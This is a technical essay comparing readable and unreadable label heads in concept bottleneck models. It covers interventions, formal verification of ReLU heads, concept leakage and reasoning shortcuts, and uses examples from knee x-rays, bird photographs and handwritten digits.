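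The model passes a board to a person when its confidence is too low, and the person can verify concepts for it. For three of the four kinds of model tested, 38% to 49% of these boards still went back to the person after all 27 concepts had been verified. The heads had low confidence on boards that broke only a few rules. Testing the combinations with one or two broken rules would have shown this before anyone used the heads.

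Few of the models in the literature are this easy to tabulate. As Shin and colleagues note, the ten x-ray concepts take four values each, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. A computer could tabulate all of these, but the 2020 head receives predicted scores that can fall anywhere between the four values. The table would show what the head does only after a radiologist has corrected all ten concepts. Rounding the scores first would make the table complete but might reduce accuracy. A full table is not feasible for the 112 bird concepts.

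A complete table can also be hard to understand. If its 1,024 labels follow a simple pattern, someone can write it as a short rule and use that rule as the head. Otherwise, a person can look up any case but still has no general account of how the concepts combine. The defender is right that the network's inner form does not matter for small heads, because users can get everything it computes from the table. But a few interventions on individual patients would not replace the table.

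### Black boxes that respond to edits

If being able to edit concepts is enough, it should not matter whether the model has a bottleneck at all. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to make concept edits on ordinary neural networks. It needs a small set of examples with concept labels and works in three steps:

1. Train a probe q that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer of the network.
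2. When a user enters concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that are close to z and from which the probe predicts c′. The search minimises λ × (error of q(z′) against c′) + (distance between z and z′), where λ sets how strictly the probe's output has to match the user's values.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get a new label.

A model's intervenability is its average label error before concept edits minus its average error after them. The layers after the probe can be trained to increase it.

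Without this extra training, the edits improved predictions on simulated data and animal photographs, but not on chest x-rays. The x-ray task was to predict whether a radiologist's report recorded any finding, and the concepts were 13 other items taken from the reports. After the training, edits helped the x-ray network more than they helped a concept bottleneck model. The trained network was also more accurate before any edits, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

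This network is at least as interpretable as the bottleneck model if we judge interpretability by how a model responds to edits. Laguna and colleagues say that intervenability can help people evaluate a black box's interpretability, because it shows whether the network represents certain concepts and uses them. But they describe these networks as not interpretable by design, and the editing procedure doesn't make the later layers readable.

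The defender can reply that the argument also relied on step 1, that the head receives only named concepts. In a bottleneck model with ten concepts, changing the spur score changes one number and leaves the other nine unchanged. In the black box, many activations would satisfy the probe, and the procedure chooses among them using a distance measure that the researchers picked. The edit may also alter other information, or leave evidence of the spur that the probe did not detect. The user can see that the label changed, but can't be sure that the spur was the reason.

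Debot and Marra support this reply, pointing out that a model can respond strongly to corrections because it uses its concepts heavily, and still carry a lot of information about the label through a sidechannel. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to edits, including deliberately wrong ones. It finds that models whose internal evidence for each concept is better aligned and more concentrated gain more from correct values and lose more from incorrect ones. These claims are compatible, because a weak response is a warning sign but a strong one does not show that the model uses only its concepts.

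A model that nobody would call opaque can also respond little to edits. If the encoder always predicts every concept correctly, replacing its predictions with the true values changes nothing, so the intervenability is zero however simple the head is. Laguna and colleagues make a similar point about networks whose activations match the concepts almost perfectly. Intervenability therefore measures how much a model gains from corrections, which is useful to a doctor but differs from how well the doctor understands the model.

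The reply saves the argument from Laguna and colleagues' example, but makes it depend on the bottleneck instead of interventions. The argument then fails wherever the concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, as in the x-ray model that got worse with corrections and the robot model trained on automatic labels, even though both have a bottleneck of named concepts. Users can test for this without inspecting the head by rounding each score to the model's own yes-or-no answer, as Skirzyński and colleagues did. If the labels change, the head was using information in the scores beyond those answers.

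## The case that an unreadable head is a relabelled black box

Suppose a bottleneck works as intended, and the label head receives only a clean yes or no for each named concept. Critics of unreadable heads say that users would still know only which concepts the model detected, not how it used them to choose a label. A radiologist can see that the model detected a spur and a narrow joint space and gave the knee grade 2. She can't see whether the spur affected the grade, whether it would affect the next patient's grade, or what grade the model would give an untried combination of findings.

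Debot and colleagues wrote in 2024 that concepts show what a model detects in an image, while other explanation methods show only which parts of the image it uses. But they objected that a black-box head gives no insight into which concepts it uses or how it combines them.

### Predicting the model's answer

Pietro Barbiero and Giuseppe Marra, who co-wrote that paper, have since developed the objection with colleagues. All of them design readable heads, and they argue from definitions and examples rather than from experiments with users.

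*Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, by Barbiero and colleagues, formalizes its test of whether users can predict a system's output as "inference equivariance". A user who translates the model's inputs into their own terms and reasons from there should reach the same answer as the model. In the paper's example, Donald Duck is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel with eight positions and a display that shows a number. He turns the wheel to 6, and later the display reads 1 and he is sweating. He concludes that higher positions give more heat and lower numbers on the display, and he expects to be comfortable at position 4. When he tries it, the display reads 2, which he takes to mean "comfortable". This matches his own reasoning from position 4 to medium heat to comfort. If the two match at every position, the thermostat is globally interpretable to him, and if they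 match only at some, it is locally interpretable.

Donald learns all this by turning the wheel, which has only eight positions. This seems to support the defenders of interventions, but Barbiero and colleagues also describe a thermostat with 100 knobs, where he would have to test every configuration. They cite a classic estimate that people can handle about seven variables at a time.

This is why they ask for functional transparency as well as the semantic transparency that named concepts provide. The user must understand the function and its parameters well enough to predict the effect of changing them. Doubling the weight of "spur" in a linear head doubles the effect of a spur on every knee, but nobody can predict what doubling one hidden weight in an MLP head will do to the grades.

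*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) makes the demand for a readable head less absolute. It holds that any function is interpretable in principle, but that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the user. By this definition, an MLP head is partly interpretable to a radiologist who can predict its grades for typical knees but not for unusual ones.

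Their later paper is stricter. In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argued that predicting a model's outputs is necessary but not enough. They add a condition called structural invariance, which requires the model to come from a family of functions that the user can reason about. Their example is exclusive-or. A student who can only think in weighted sums can't reproduce it. A researcher can, because she also thinks in functions of the form

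a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃ max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1) + b.

The paper concludes that a concept-based model fails the condition if its head is an arbitrary deep network, because such a head has no well-defined structure. It gives the example of a medical risk score that must never fall when a risk factor rises. An unconstrained network is not interpretable for that purpose, however accurate it is.

The researcher's formula is itself a tiny ReLU network, nearly identical to the two-unit head that solved exclusive-or in the knee example. So the researcher's example counts against heads that are too large or too irregular for their users to reason about, rather than against neural heads in general. The paper doesn't give a threshold for either.

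### What changing one concept at a time misses

Suppose a model recommends surgery only when a knee has both a spur and a narrow joint space.

| Spur | Narrowing | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a model recommends surgery only when a knee has both a spur and narrowing. For a knee with neither, a radiologist sets only the spur to "yes", then only the narrowing, and the recommendation stays the same both times. Both concepts look irrelevant, although the recommendation depends on nothing else. The same thing happens if the model recommends surgery for either finding and the knee has both, since removing one still leaves the other.

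Watching the model's score instead of its final answer would not necessarily help. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, spur + narrowing − 1) outputs exactly zero in the first three rows, so the score would not move. What she learns depends on the patient. If she had started with a knee that had one of the two findings, a single change would have shown her that the other one mattered. For a label that requires five findings at once, a knee with none of them would show no response until she had changed all five.

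Changing one concept at a time is enough to recover a linear head, because each concept has a fixed effect. Someone who can see the total scores for all 200 bird species would need 113 runs, one with every concept absent and one with each of the 112 concepts present on its own. But users could learn the same thing by reading the weights. With an MLP head, the effect of a change can depend on the other concepts, so it is only certain for the combinations someone has tried.

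### Counting the combinations

A user who knows about this problem could change several concepts at once. For one photograph with 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are 112 ways to change a single concept, 6,216 ways to change two and 227,920 ways to change three. A computer that tested a billion combinations per second would need more than ten million times the age of the universe to test all 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) combinations.

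In their 2025 *Foundations* paper, Barbiero and colleagues argue that concepts make the problem tractable because a model has far fewer concepts than pixels. Their example of an intractable case is a 10 × 10 image of black-or-white pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. The bird concepts have 4,096 times as many possible values. A bottleneck of named concepts therefore makes a model checkable only if the number of concepts is also small.

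The raw count exaggerates the problem, since many concepts are mutually exclusive. Suppose the 112 concepts formed 28 groups of four, such as four possible wing colours, with exactly one true in each group. There would be 4²⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, valid combinations. The same computer would finish in a little over two years, and a few hundred such computers would finish in days.

Most valid combinations also never occur in nature. Because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, a head trained on the true labels receives at most 200 different combinations. In use it receives more, because the encoder makes mistakes, about five per bird in the experiments of De Santis and colleagues. About 28 billion combinations differ from some species' labels by at most five mistakes, and a computer could run a small head on all of them in hours. Allowing ten mistakes raises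 the number to about 10¹⁶. One could therefore check an MLP head on its most likely inputs, but not on every possible input.

The same fact makes interventions harder to interpret. If a user takes a crow's profile and changes its wings to red, the result probably matches no species, so the head never trained on it. The new label shows how the head extrapolates, which may have little to do with how it distinguishes real birds. This may have happened in Shin and colleagues' experiment with hidden body parts, where entering zeros multiplied the error more than sevenfold. A linear head also gives unreliable labels for such combinations, but the user can at least work out those labels beforehand from its weights.

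### Checking a rule before anyone uses the model

A readable head lets people check a rule for every possible input at once. For Debot and colleagues' rule that the model must never call anything blue an apple, take a linear head that predicts "apple" when this total is above zero:

−2 + 2 × red + 1.5 × round − 4 × blue.

To check the rule, we set blue to 1 and, for the other concepts, count every positive weight and ignore every negative one. This gives the highest total a blue object can get, −2 + 2 + 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Because that is below zero, the rule always holds. With 112 concepts, the check would still be a single sum, although it covers 2¹¹¹ combinations.

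The check is harder when the head picks the highest of 200 totals, because "apple" then has to beat 199 other classes at once. If the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, linear programming, which is fast, can determine whether any blue object is classified as an apple. If the scores must be exactly 0 or 1, the check requires integer programming, for which no known method is always fast, so even a linear head doesn't guarantee a quick check. But if linear programming finds no blue apple across the full range from 0 to 1, there is none among the exact scores either, so the fast method often settles the question.

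Debot and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their own model, which picks one of several learned logic rules for each input. On celebrity photographs, with 12 concepts, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for someone it has scored as bald. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, they verified that no rule requires one image to show two different digits.

These demonstrations did not need a readable head. The checking program went through the possible combinations of concepts, and the same test would take 2,048 runs on an MLP head, one for each combination of the 12 concepts that includes "bald". Logic rules have an advantage when there are more concepts because, as Debot and colleagues point out, established verification software can check the rules against the required property without listing every case.

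A check like this covers only the head. If the encoder fails to detect that a fruit is blue, the model may still classify it as an apple, whatever kind of head it has.

### Verifying an MLP head

Software can also prove that a neural network obeys a rule without trying every input. The leading tools calculate limits on each unit's output, and split the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. The exclusive-or head from earlier, which computes h₁ = max(0, c₁ + c₂), h₂ = max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1) and ŷ = h₁ − 2h₂, is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose the rule is that ŷ never exceeds 1 when both scores lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

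1. The sum c₁ + c₂ is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ shows only that ŷ is at most 2, which does not prove the rule.
2. Split the inputs by whether the sum is above 1. If it is not, h₂ is zero and ŷ equals the sum, which is at most 1.
3. If the sum is above 1, ŷ equals 2 minus the sum, which is below 1. The rule holds in both cases, so it always holds.

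This method covers in-between scores, so a verifier could test rules about the 2020 x-ray head that a table can't settle. One such rule is that a joint without spurs or narrowing never receives the top grade. To test it, the verifier would let the spur and narrowing scores vary over the range that counts as "absent" and let the other scores vary freely.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a head with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, although the limits usually rule out many of them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking if-then rules on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule quickly, but no known method can always confirm a true rule quickly as networks grow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard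 even with a single hidden layer and one output.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why verifying a network can be hard by building a logic puzzle into one. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and m conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements about the variables is true. A ReLU network with 4n + 2m + 1 units can count how many conditions a set of answers satisfies. Proving that its output never reaches m is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. With 112 concepts as the variables and 100 conditions, the network would need only 649 units. A head trained on photographs of birds is unlikely to contain such a puzzle, so it may be much easier to verify than the worst case.

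Wurm also proves that checking monotonicity (for example, that a grade never falls when a finding gets worse) is in the same complexity class as checking rules about output ranges. Existing tools can therefore check it by comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ in one concept. He notes that regulators impose monotonicity requirements in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

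The best evidence on what these tools can handle comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks the tools were tested on this year, several of which are close in size to an MLP head.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Time limit per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray label head from 2020, for comparison | 10 concept scores | 100 | not in the competition |
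| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 measurements | 300 | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 30 numbers per sentence | 128 | 20 seconds |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 2 to 100 yes-or-no variables | up to about 700 | set per puzzle |

The logic puzzles most closely resemble an MLP head on yes-or-no concepts. The organisers include them because they know the right answers in advance and can catch the tools' mistakes. The winning tool settled 3,164 tasks in the main track and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers, so a user would have to choose a tool carefully before relying on its proof.

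None of the competition's networks is the label head of a concept bottleneck model, so the comparison rests on size alone. But the difficulty of verification also depends on how much of the input space a rule covers. In the sentence task, each rule covers a small region around one sentence and its rewordings, whereas the rule about blue apples covers half of all possible inputs. Verifying rules about the x-ray head looks feasible because it has few inputs and units. The evidence does not settle whether it is feasible for an MLP on 112 concepts.

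Developers can also build a rule into the head from the start. *SMiLE* (2025) presents a method for provably enforcing properties such as monotonicity and fairness in neural networks. One of its monotonic networks has five hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. A head of that size would be unreadable, but a radiologist could understand the guarantee that came with it.

### The linear head as a standard

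Defenders of MLP heads can reply that linear heads are not very readable either. To work out the linear bird head's answer for one photograph by hand, a person would have to go through its 22,400 weights, add up as many as 112 numbers for each of 200 species, and compare the totals. Few people would pass the test that a user should be able to predict the model's output.

The weights can also mislead. Suppose black wings and a black back always occur together in the training data. A head that gives each a weight of 1 towards "crow" makes the same predictions on that data as one that gives the wings 3 and the back −1. Someone reading the second head would conclude that a black back counts against a crow. The two heads would also respond differently if a user changed only the wings, although both fit the training data equally well.

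Linear heads also fail completely on some tasks. When Debot and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, the linear head got 0% of the answers right and an MLP head got 97%. The linear head fails for the same reason as in the damaged-knee example, since a sum can come from several pairs of digits (8 is 3 + 5, but also 4 + 4). Its weights would be easy to read, but the model would be useless. Barbiero and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper on symmetries that linear heads are often weak classifiers.

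Still, people can read the linear head in parts, despite its size. A birder who wonders why the model confuses two species can subtract one row of weights from the other and get 112 numbers, each showing how much a concept favours one species over the other. She can sort them and look at the ten largest. Those numbers apply to every bird, and she can ignore the other 198 species. She can't read any part of an MLP head this way, because the effect of each hidden unit depends on which other units are on.

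### With few concepts and with many

With about ten concepts, the objection is mostly answered. If the scores are yes or no, users can tabulate the head's output for every combination of them. If the scores take in-between values, a verifier can probably prove or refute the rules that matter. If a developer deploys such a head without checking it, the problem is that they skipped a feasible check, not that the head is an MLP. The remaining objection is that the table may be hard to summarise.

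With a hundred concepts, the argument about verification is weaker than Debot and colleagues suggest, because tools may be able to prove some rules about an MLP of that size. The argument about understanding isn't weakened, because a verifier checks only the rules that someone thinks to test. To understand the head without reading it, a user would need a set of rules that fixes the label for every input, which Wurm calls an exhaustive set, and an MLP head doesn't supply one.

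Finding rules can also be harder than checking them. A user might ask whether some choice of wing colour and beak shape leads to "crow" whatever the other concepts are. Wurm studies such questions as a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a network to give a certain answer. He proves that these questions belong to a harder class than checking a single rule. For a few concepts, a user could check each choice in turn, but the number of choices doubles with every yes-or-no concept added.

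"Relabelled black box" is still too harsh a name for a model whose scores measure the concepts they are named after. Even with an unreadable head, a bottleneck lets people state their requirements in their own words. For an ordinary image network, the nearest equivalent to the rule about blue apples would be one about pixels, such as Debot and colleagues' "never predict class 'apple' when there are less than ten red pixels", which a grocer would not think to ask for. An MLP head with a proof that grades never fall as findings get worse could satisfy a hospital that needs only that guarantee, but not one whose doctors must explain to patients how the findings led to the grade.

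## What a flexible head can read from concept scores beyond their meaning

In concept leakage, a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. A score of 0.9 for "bone spur" can reflect a spur and also something else about the x-ray, and training will push the label head to use the extra information if it helps predict the label. The form of the head affects how much of that information it can use. Leakage violates an assumption shared by defenders and critics of unreadable heads, that a score reflects only its named concept.

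### One score in three bands

Suppose a model has a single concept, "bone spur", and sorts knees into classes A and B. Every knee has a spur, and the encoder always gives it a score above 0.5, but the exact score varies with the class:

| Score | Class | Concept after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | A | present |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | B | present |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | A | present |

If the three bands are equally common, someone who knows only that the spur is present does best by always guessing A, which is right for two thirds of the knees.

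A linear head predicts B when b + w × score is above zero. That total crosses zero at only one score, so the head can cut the range only once. Wherever the cut falls, the head gets at least a third of the knees wrong. An MLP head needs only two ReLU units to separate the classes. With s as the score, it computes

h₁ = max(0, s − 0.7), h₂ = max(0, s − 0.75), ŷ = h₁ − 2h₂

and predicts B when ŷ is above zero. The output starts to rise at 0.7, peaks at 0.75 and is back to zero at 0.8, so the head classifies every knee correctly. All of the improvement, from 67% to 100%, is leakage, because the concept is the same for every knee.

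When a radiologist confirms the spur by setting its score to 1, the output becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the model moves every class B knee to class A. Her correction is true, but it makes the model worse. Tabulating the head on hard scores would not have revealed this problem. The head gives A for both 0 and 1, so the table doesn't show that the model ever predicts B.

Linear heads can also use leakage if it follows a simpler pattern. If class B filled the whole range from 0.7 to 0.9, one cut would be enough. With two concepts, a linear head can also compare scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an encoder that scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Both animals have both features, but a head that subtracts one score from the other can tell them apart. An MLP can compute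 anything a linear head can, so it can use at least as much leaked information, and sometimes more.

The training method probably affects how much this difference matters. In sequential training, the encoder is trained without the labels, so concept training alone determines how the scores encode any extra information, and a flexible head has a better chance of decoding it than a linear head. In joint training, the label error also shapes the encoder, which can learn to encode the information in a form that even a linear head can use.

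### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle", a head that received the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck worked, no model should have done much better than the oracle.

| Training | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
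|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was nearly as accurate with one concept as with ten, so its single score carried far more information about the grade than the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent training avoid this, because both performed much like the oracle. But the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and the same error for the tenth. The independent model was sometimes better than the oracle and sometimes worse.

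That pattern suggests that some leakage occurs without joint training, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) soon showed this directly in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a head that received their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the encoder first, froze it, and then trained an MLP head on its probabilities, and this head reached 69% accuracy.

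The encoder's probability for "four" depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between fours and other digits, so it ranks the images by how much they resemble a four. This ranking roughly followed the main direction in which the images differ, and an image's position along that direction alone predicted whether its digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The concepts don't even need a meaning. In another test on four of the digits, Mahinpei and colleagues made up concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and recording which side of each plane an image fell on. They then predicted odd or even from soft and hard versions of these concepts:

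| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard scores | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that took the pixels directly as input reached 99%. Rounding removes some of the extra information, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can describe an image fairly well even if none of the questions makes sense to a person.

Leakage can also supply information about a concept missing from the list. In a third test, the label was true if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, and the model had annotations for only two of them. When those two agree, the label is certain, but when they differ, it depends entirely on the third, so the two true values alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models with two scores were more than 90% accurate. Each score predicted the missing concept with an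 AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score without leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed the basic result on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the label. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate, but hard scores brought its accuracy back down to about 50%.

Havasi and colleagues then measured how leakage affects concept predictions and interventions. On the bird photographs, a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) identified the species 82.1% of the time but predicted all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1% of the photographs. A model with hard scores predicted them all correctly for 68%. When Havasi and colleagues set concepts to their true values, the sequential and joint models quickly became less accurate, and they still made mistakes after every concept was correct. Koh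 and colleagues had found that corrections helped such models on the same birds. The results may differ because Koh and colleagues replaced logits with typical values for "present" and "absent", whereas Havasi and colleagues set probabilities to 0 or 1.

None of these studies changed only the head, so they don't show whether leakage grows with its flexibility. Mahinpei and colleagues used an MLP head for the digits and varied the encoder. On a small artificial task, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. The predicted scores gave 95.9% when the encoder's outputs could take any value, and 89.5% when they had to lie between 0 and 1. In the bird experiments of Havasi and colleagues, the models with soft scores had linear heads, and the models with hard scores had a network with 200 hidden units. The models with linear heads leaked, but they also had different scores, so the leakage can't be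 attributed to the heads. The experiments show that a linear head is enough for serious leakage. The arithmetic of the bands implies that an MLP can use more of the leaked information, but these studies didn't test this directly.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the label that the predicted scores add to the true concepts:

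leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H(y | c) is the uncertainty left about the label when you know the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty left when you also know the predicted scores. In the banded example, the true concept is always "present" and the label is A two thirds of the time, so H(y | c) is 0.92 bits. The score determines the label, so H(y | ĉ, c) is zero and the leakage is 0.92 bits, whatever head the model has.

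In practice, estimating these quantities requires training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then comparing their errors. The estimate depends on the type of classifier. In the banded example, class A lies equally on both sides of class B, so a logistic regression would give the score a weight of zero, and the estimated leakage would be zero. With an MLP, the estimate would be nearly the full 0.92 bits.

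Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure with a small MLP, a random forest and XGBoost on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the scores. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but their size and stability varied with the classifier, and XGBoost was the most reliable. A few estimates were below zero because of estimation error, although true leakage cannot be negative. Because the estimates depend on the classifier, a low estimate from a weak one is not evidence that the scores are free of leakage. To measure how much leakage a particular head could exploit, a developer should use a classifier at least as flexible as that head.

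By this definition, hard scores can leak too. If an encoder wrongly predicts a spur mainly in severely arthritic knees, its yes-or-no score carries information about the grade that the true label does not. The definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* excludes this case because it counts only the information soft scores add to hard ones.

### When the concepts and the head are both wrong

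If a model learns both its concepts and its head from the labels, without concept annotations, errors in the two can cancel out and the model still predicts the labels correctly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

In their example, the input is two handwritten digits and the label is 1 if their sum is odd. The training data contain every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can learn to score each digit as 0 for even and 1 for odd, and to subtract the second score from the first:

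| Digits | True label | First score − second score |
|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in the training data) | 1 | −1 |

The true rule is exclusive-or, which no linear head can compute. But the training data lacks one of the four input combinations, so the linear head gets every training example right and every example of the missing combination wrong. A person who read this head would see that it subtracts one concept score from the other, and might object. With an MLP head, the same mistake would be hidden in the weights.

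Their main theorem gives conditions under which this can't happen. It describes a model by two functions: α, which maps the true concepts of an input to the concepts the model learned, and β, which maps the learned concepts to the label. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the input determines the true concepts, and that the true concepts determine the label.
2. Count every pair (α, β) without randomness that gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data.
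3. Subtract the pairs that are correct up to renaming. For example, a model may swap the names "odd" and "even" if its head swaps them back.
4. If nothing is left, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right head, up to renaming.

The last step also requires the head to satisfy a condition called extremality. When an encoder is unsure between two concept patterns that lead to different labels, the head's confidence in any label must not exceed its highest confidence for either pattern alone. Bortolotti and colleagues show that this condition holds for most of the models they tested, but not for every concept bottleneck model.

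Learning the head greatly increases the number of shortcuts. For the odd-sum task with digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts when the head is fixed to the true rule and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Labels that reveal more about the concepts can reduce the number to zero, as happens when the label is the sum itself instead of whether it is odd. With the sum as the label, a concept bottleneck model trained without concept annotations had F1 scores of 0.98 on the labels and 0.99 on the concepts, where 1 is perfect. On the odd-sum task, the same type of model scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the concepts.

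Most concept bottleneck models do train on annotated concepts, which rules out a wrong α if the annotations cover every concept. It does not guarantee a correct β. When two concepts nearly always occur together, the head can rely on either one, like the head that credited a crow's wings for its back. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the odd-sum task with the missing combination:

| What the model trained on, besides labels | Label score, combinations in training | Label score, missing combination |
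|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| true concepts for the encoder | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| true concepts for the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Accurate concepts alone were not enough. A later introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), draws the same conclusion. Even with both kinds of training, the head scored only 0.69 when it received the true concepts for the missing combination, and its score varied widely between runs.

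A simpler head does not necessarily protect against this. The models tended to merge different digits into one concept, because that allows a simpler rule. One model was an exception and merged almost none. Bortolotti and colleagues think this was probably because its head had more capacity, but they did not test that explanation separately.

### Linear heads on linear encoders

The strongest evidence that linear heads are not safe comes from models that are linear throughout, which are equivalent to a single linear classifier of the image features. The concept names then stop mattering. For example, suppose there are two image features and the best classifier for some class is 3x₁ + x₂.

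- With the concepts "striped" = x₁ + x₂ and "furry" = x₁ − x₂, the head 2 × striped + 1 × furry gives exactly 3x₁ + x₂.
- With the concepts "yeoxs" = x₁ and "mdacdbud" = x₁ + 2x₂, the head 2.5 × yeoxs + 0.5 × mdacdbud gives the same total.

The head can undo the encoder's mixing as long as the scores preserve the feature directions the classifier needs. A long list of random concepts usually preserves most of them.

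*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* used random strings such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud" as concepts. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, all-linear models with random strings as concepts were more than 85% accurate, and so were models with terms from Roman law. A linear classifier on the same features without any concepts reached 91.3%. Anyone can read the head of a model with Roman law concepts, but its weights would explain a photograph with words like "jurisprudentes".

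The proposed remedy is a ReLU inside the concept encoder, not in the label head. The abstract can mislead here because it describes a nonlinear layer "between concept activations and the classifier", but in the method the head is still a single linear layer. Moving the ReLU to the head would not solve the problem. The scores would still be a linear mixture of the image features, so the head would be an ordinary small network on those features, with concept names attached to its inputs.

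With the nonlinear encoder, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, so the concepts now matter. But the model with random strings still reached roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. A linear head can evidently extract a lot from meaningless scores even when the model no longer collapses into one linear classifier.

The remedy also lowers accuracy. With sensible concepts, the nonlinear model reached 82.3%, nine points below the classifier without concepts. Training the head to match both that classifier's outputs and the true labels raised this to 85.5%. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* cautions that models trained this way need further checks for leakage. The concern is reasonable, since the head learns to copy a classifier that never used the concepts.

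### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every score to yes or no is the most direct remedy. In the banded example, the MLP head would receive 1 for every knee, so it could not use differences between the scores. On the birds, the hard model of Havasi and colleagues was 79.5% accurate with its nonlinear head, compared with 82.7% for their best soft model. They recovered most of the difference by changing the encoder, which normally predicts each concept separately and so can predict both "fur" and "scales" for one animal. Their version predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make the later ones. It reached 81.7% accuracy and got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the photographs, but took about five times as long to train.

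Independent training is the other common remedy. Its head trains only on true values, so it can't learn what a score of 0.75 implies about the label. This lowered accuracy more on the birds, where the independently trained soft model reached 72.8%. It also doesn't determine how the head treats in-between scores when the model is in use. A linear head gives a score of 0.65 exactly 65% of the concept's full effect. An MLP head could respond in almost any way to scores between the values it trained on, so it makes sense to combine independent training with rounding.

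These accuracy losses are for a list of concepts that nearly determines the species. They are much larger when the list is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is then worth having (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units was 73.3% accurate. Both had linear heads.

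Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes, so that correcting a concept doesn't destroy that information. To encourage this, the method also penalizes wrong labels predicted after all concepts are set to their true values. Corrections improved accuracy in models trained this way, even with 500 unnamed units, and in an ordinary network trained with this penalty but no concept training.

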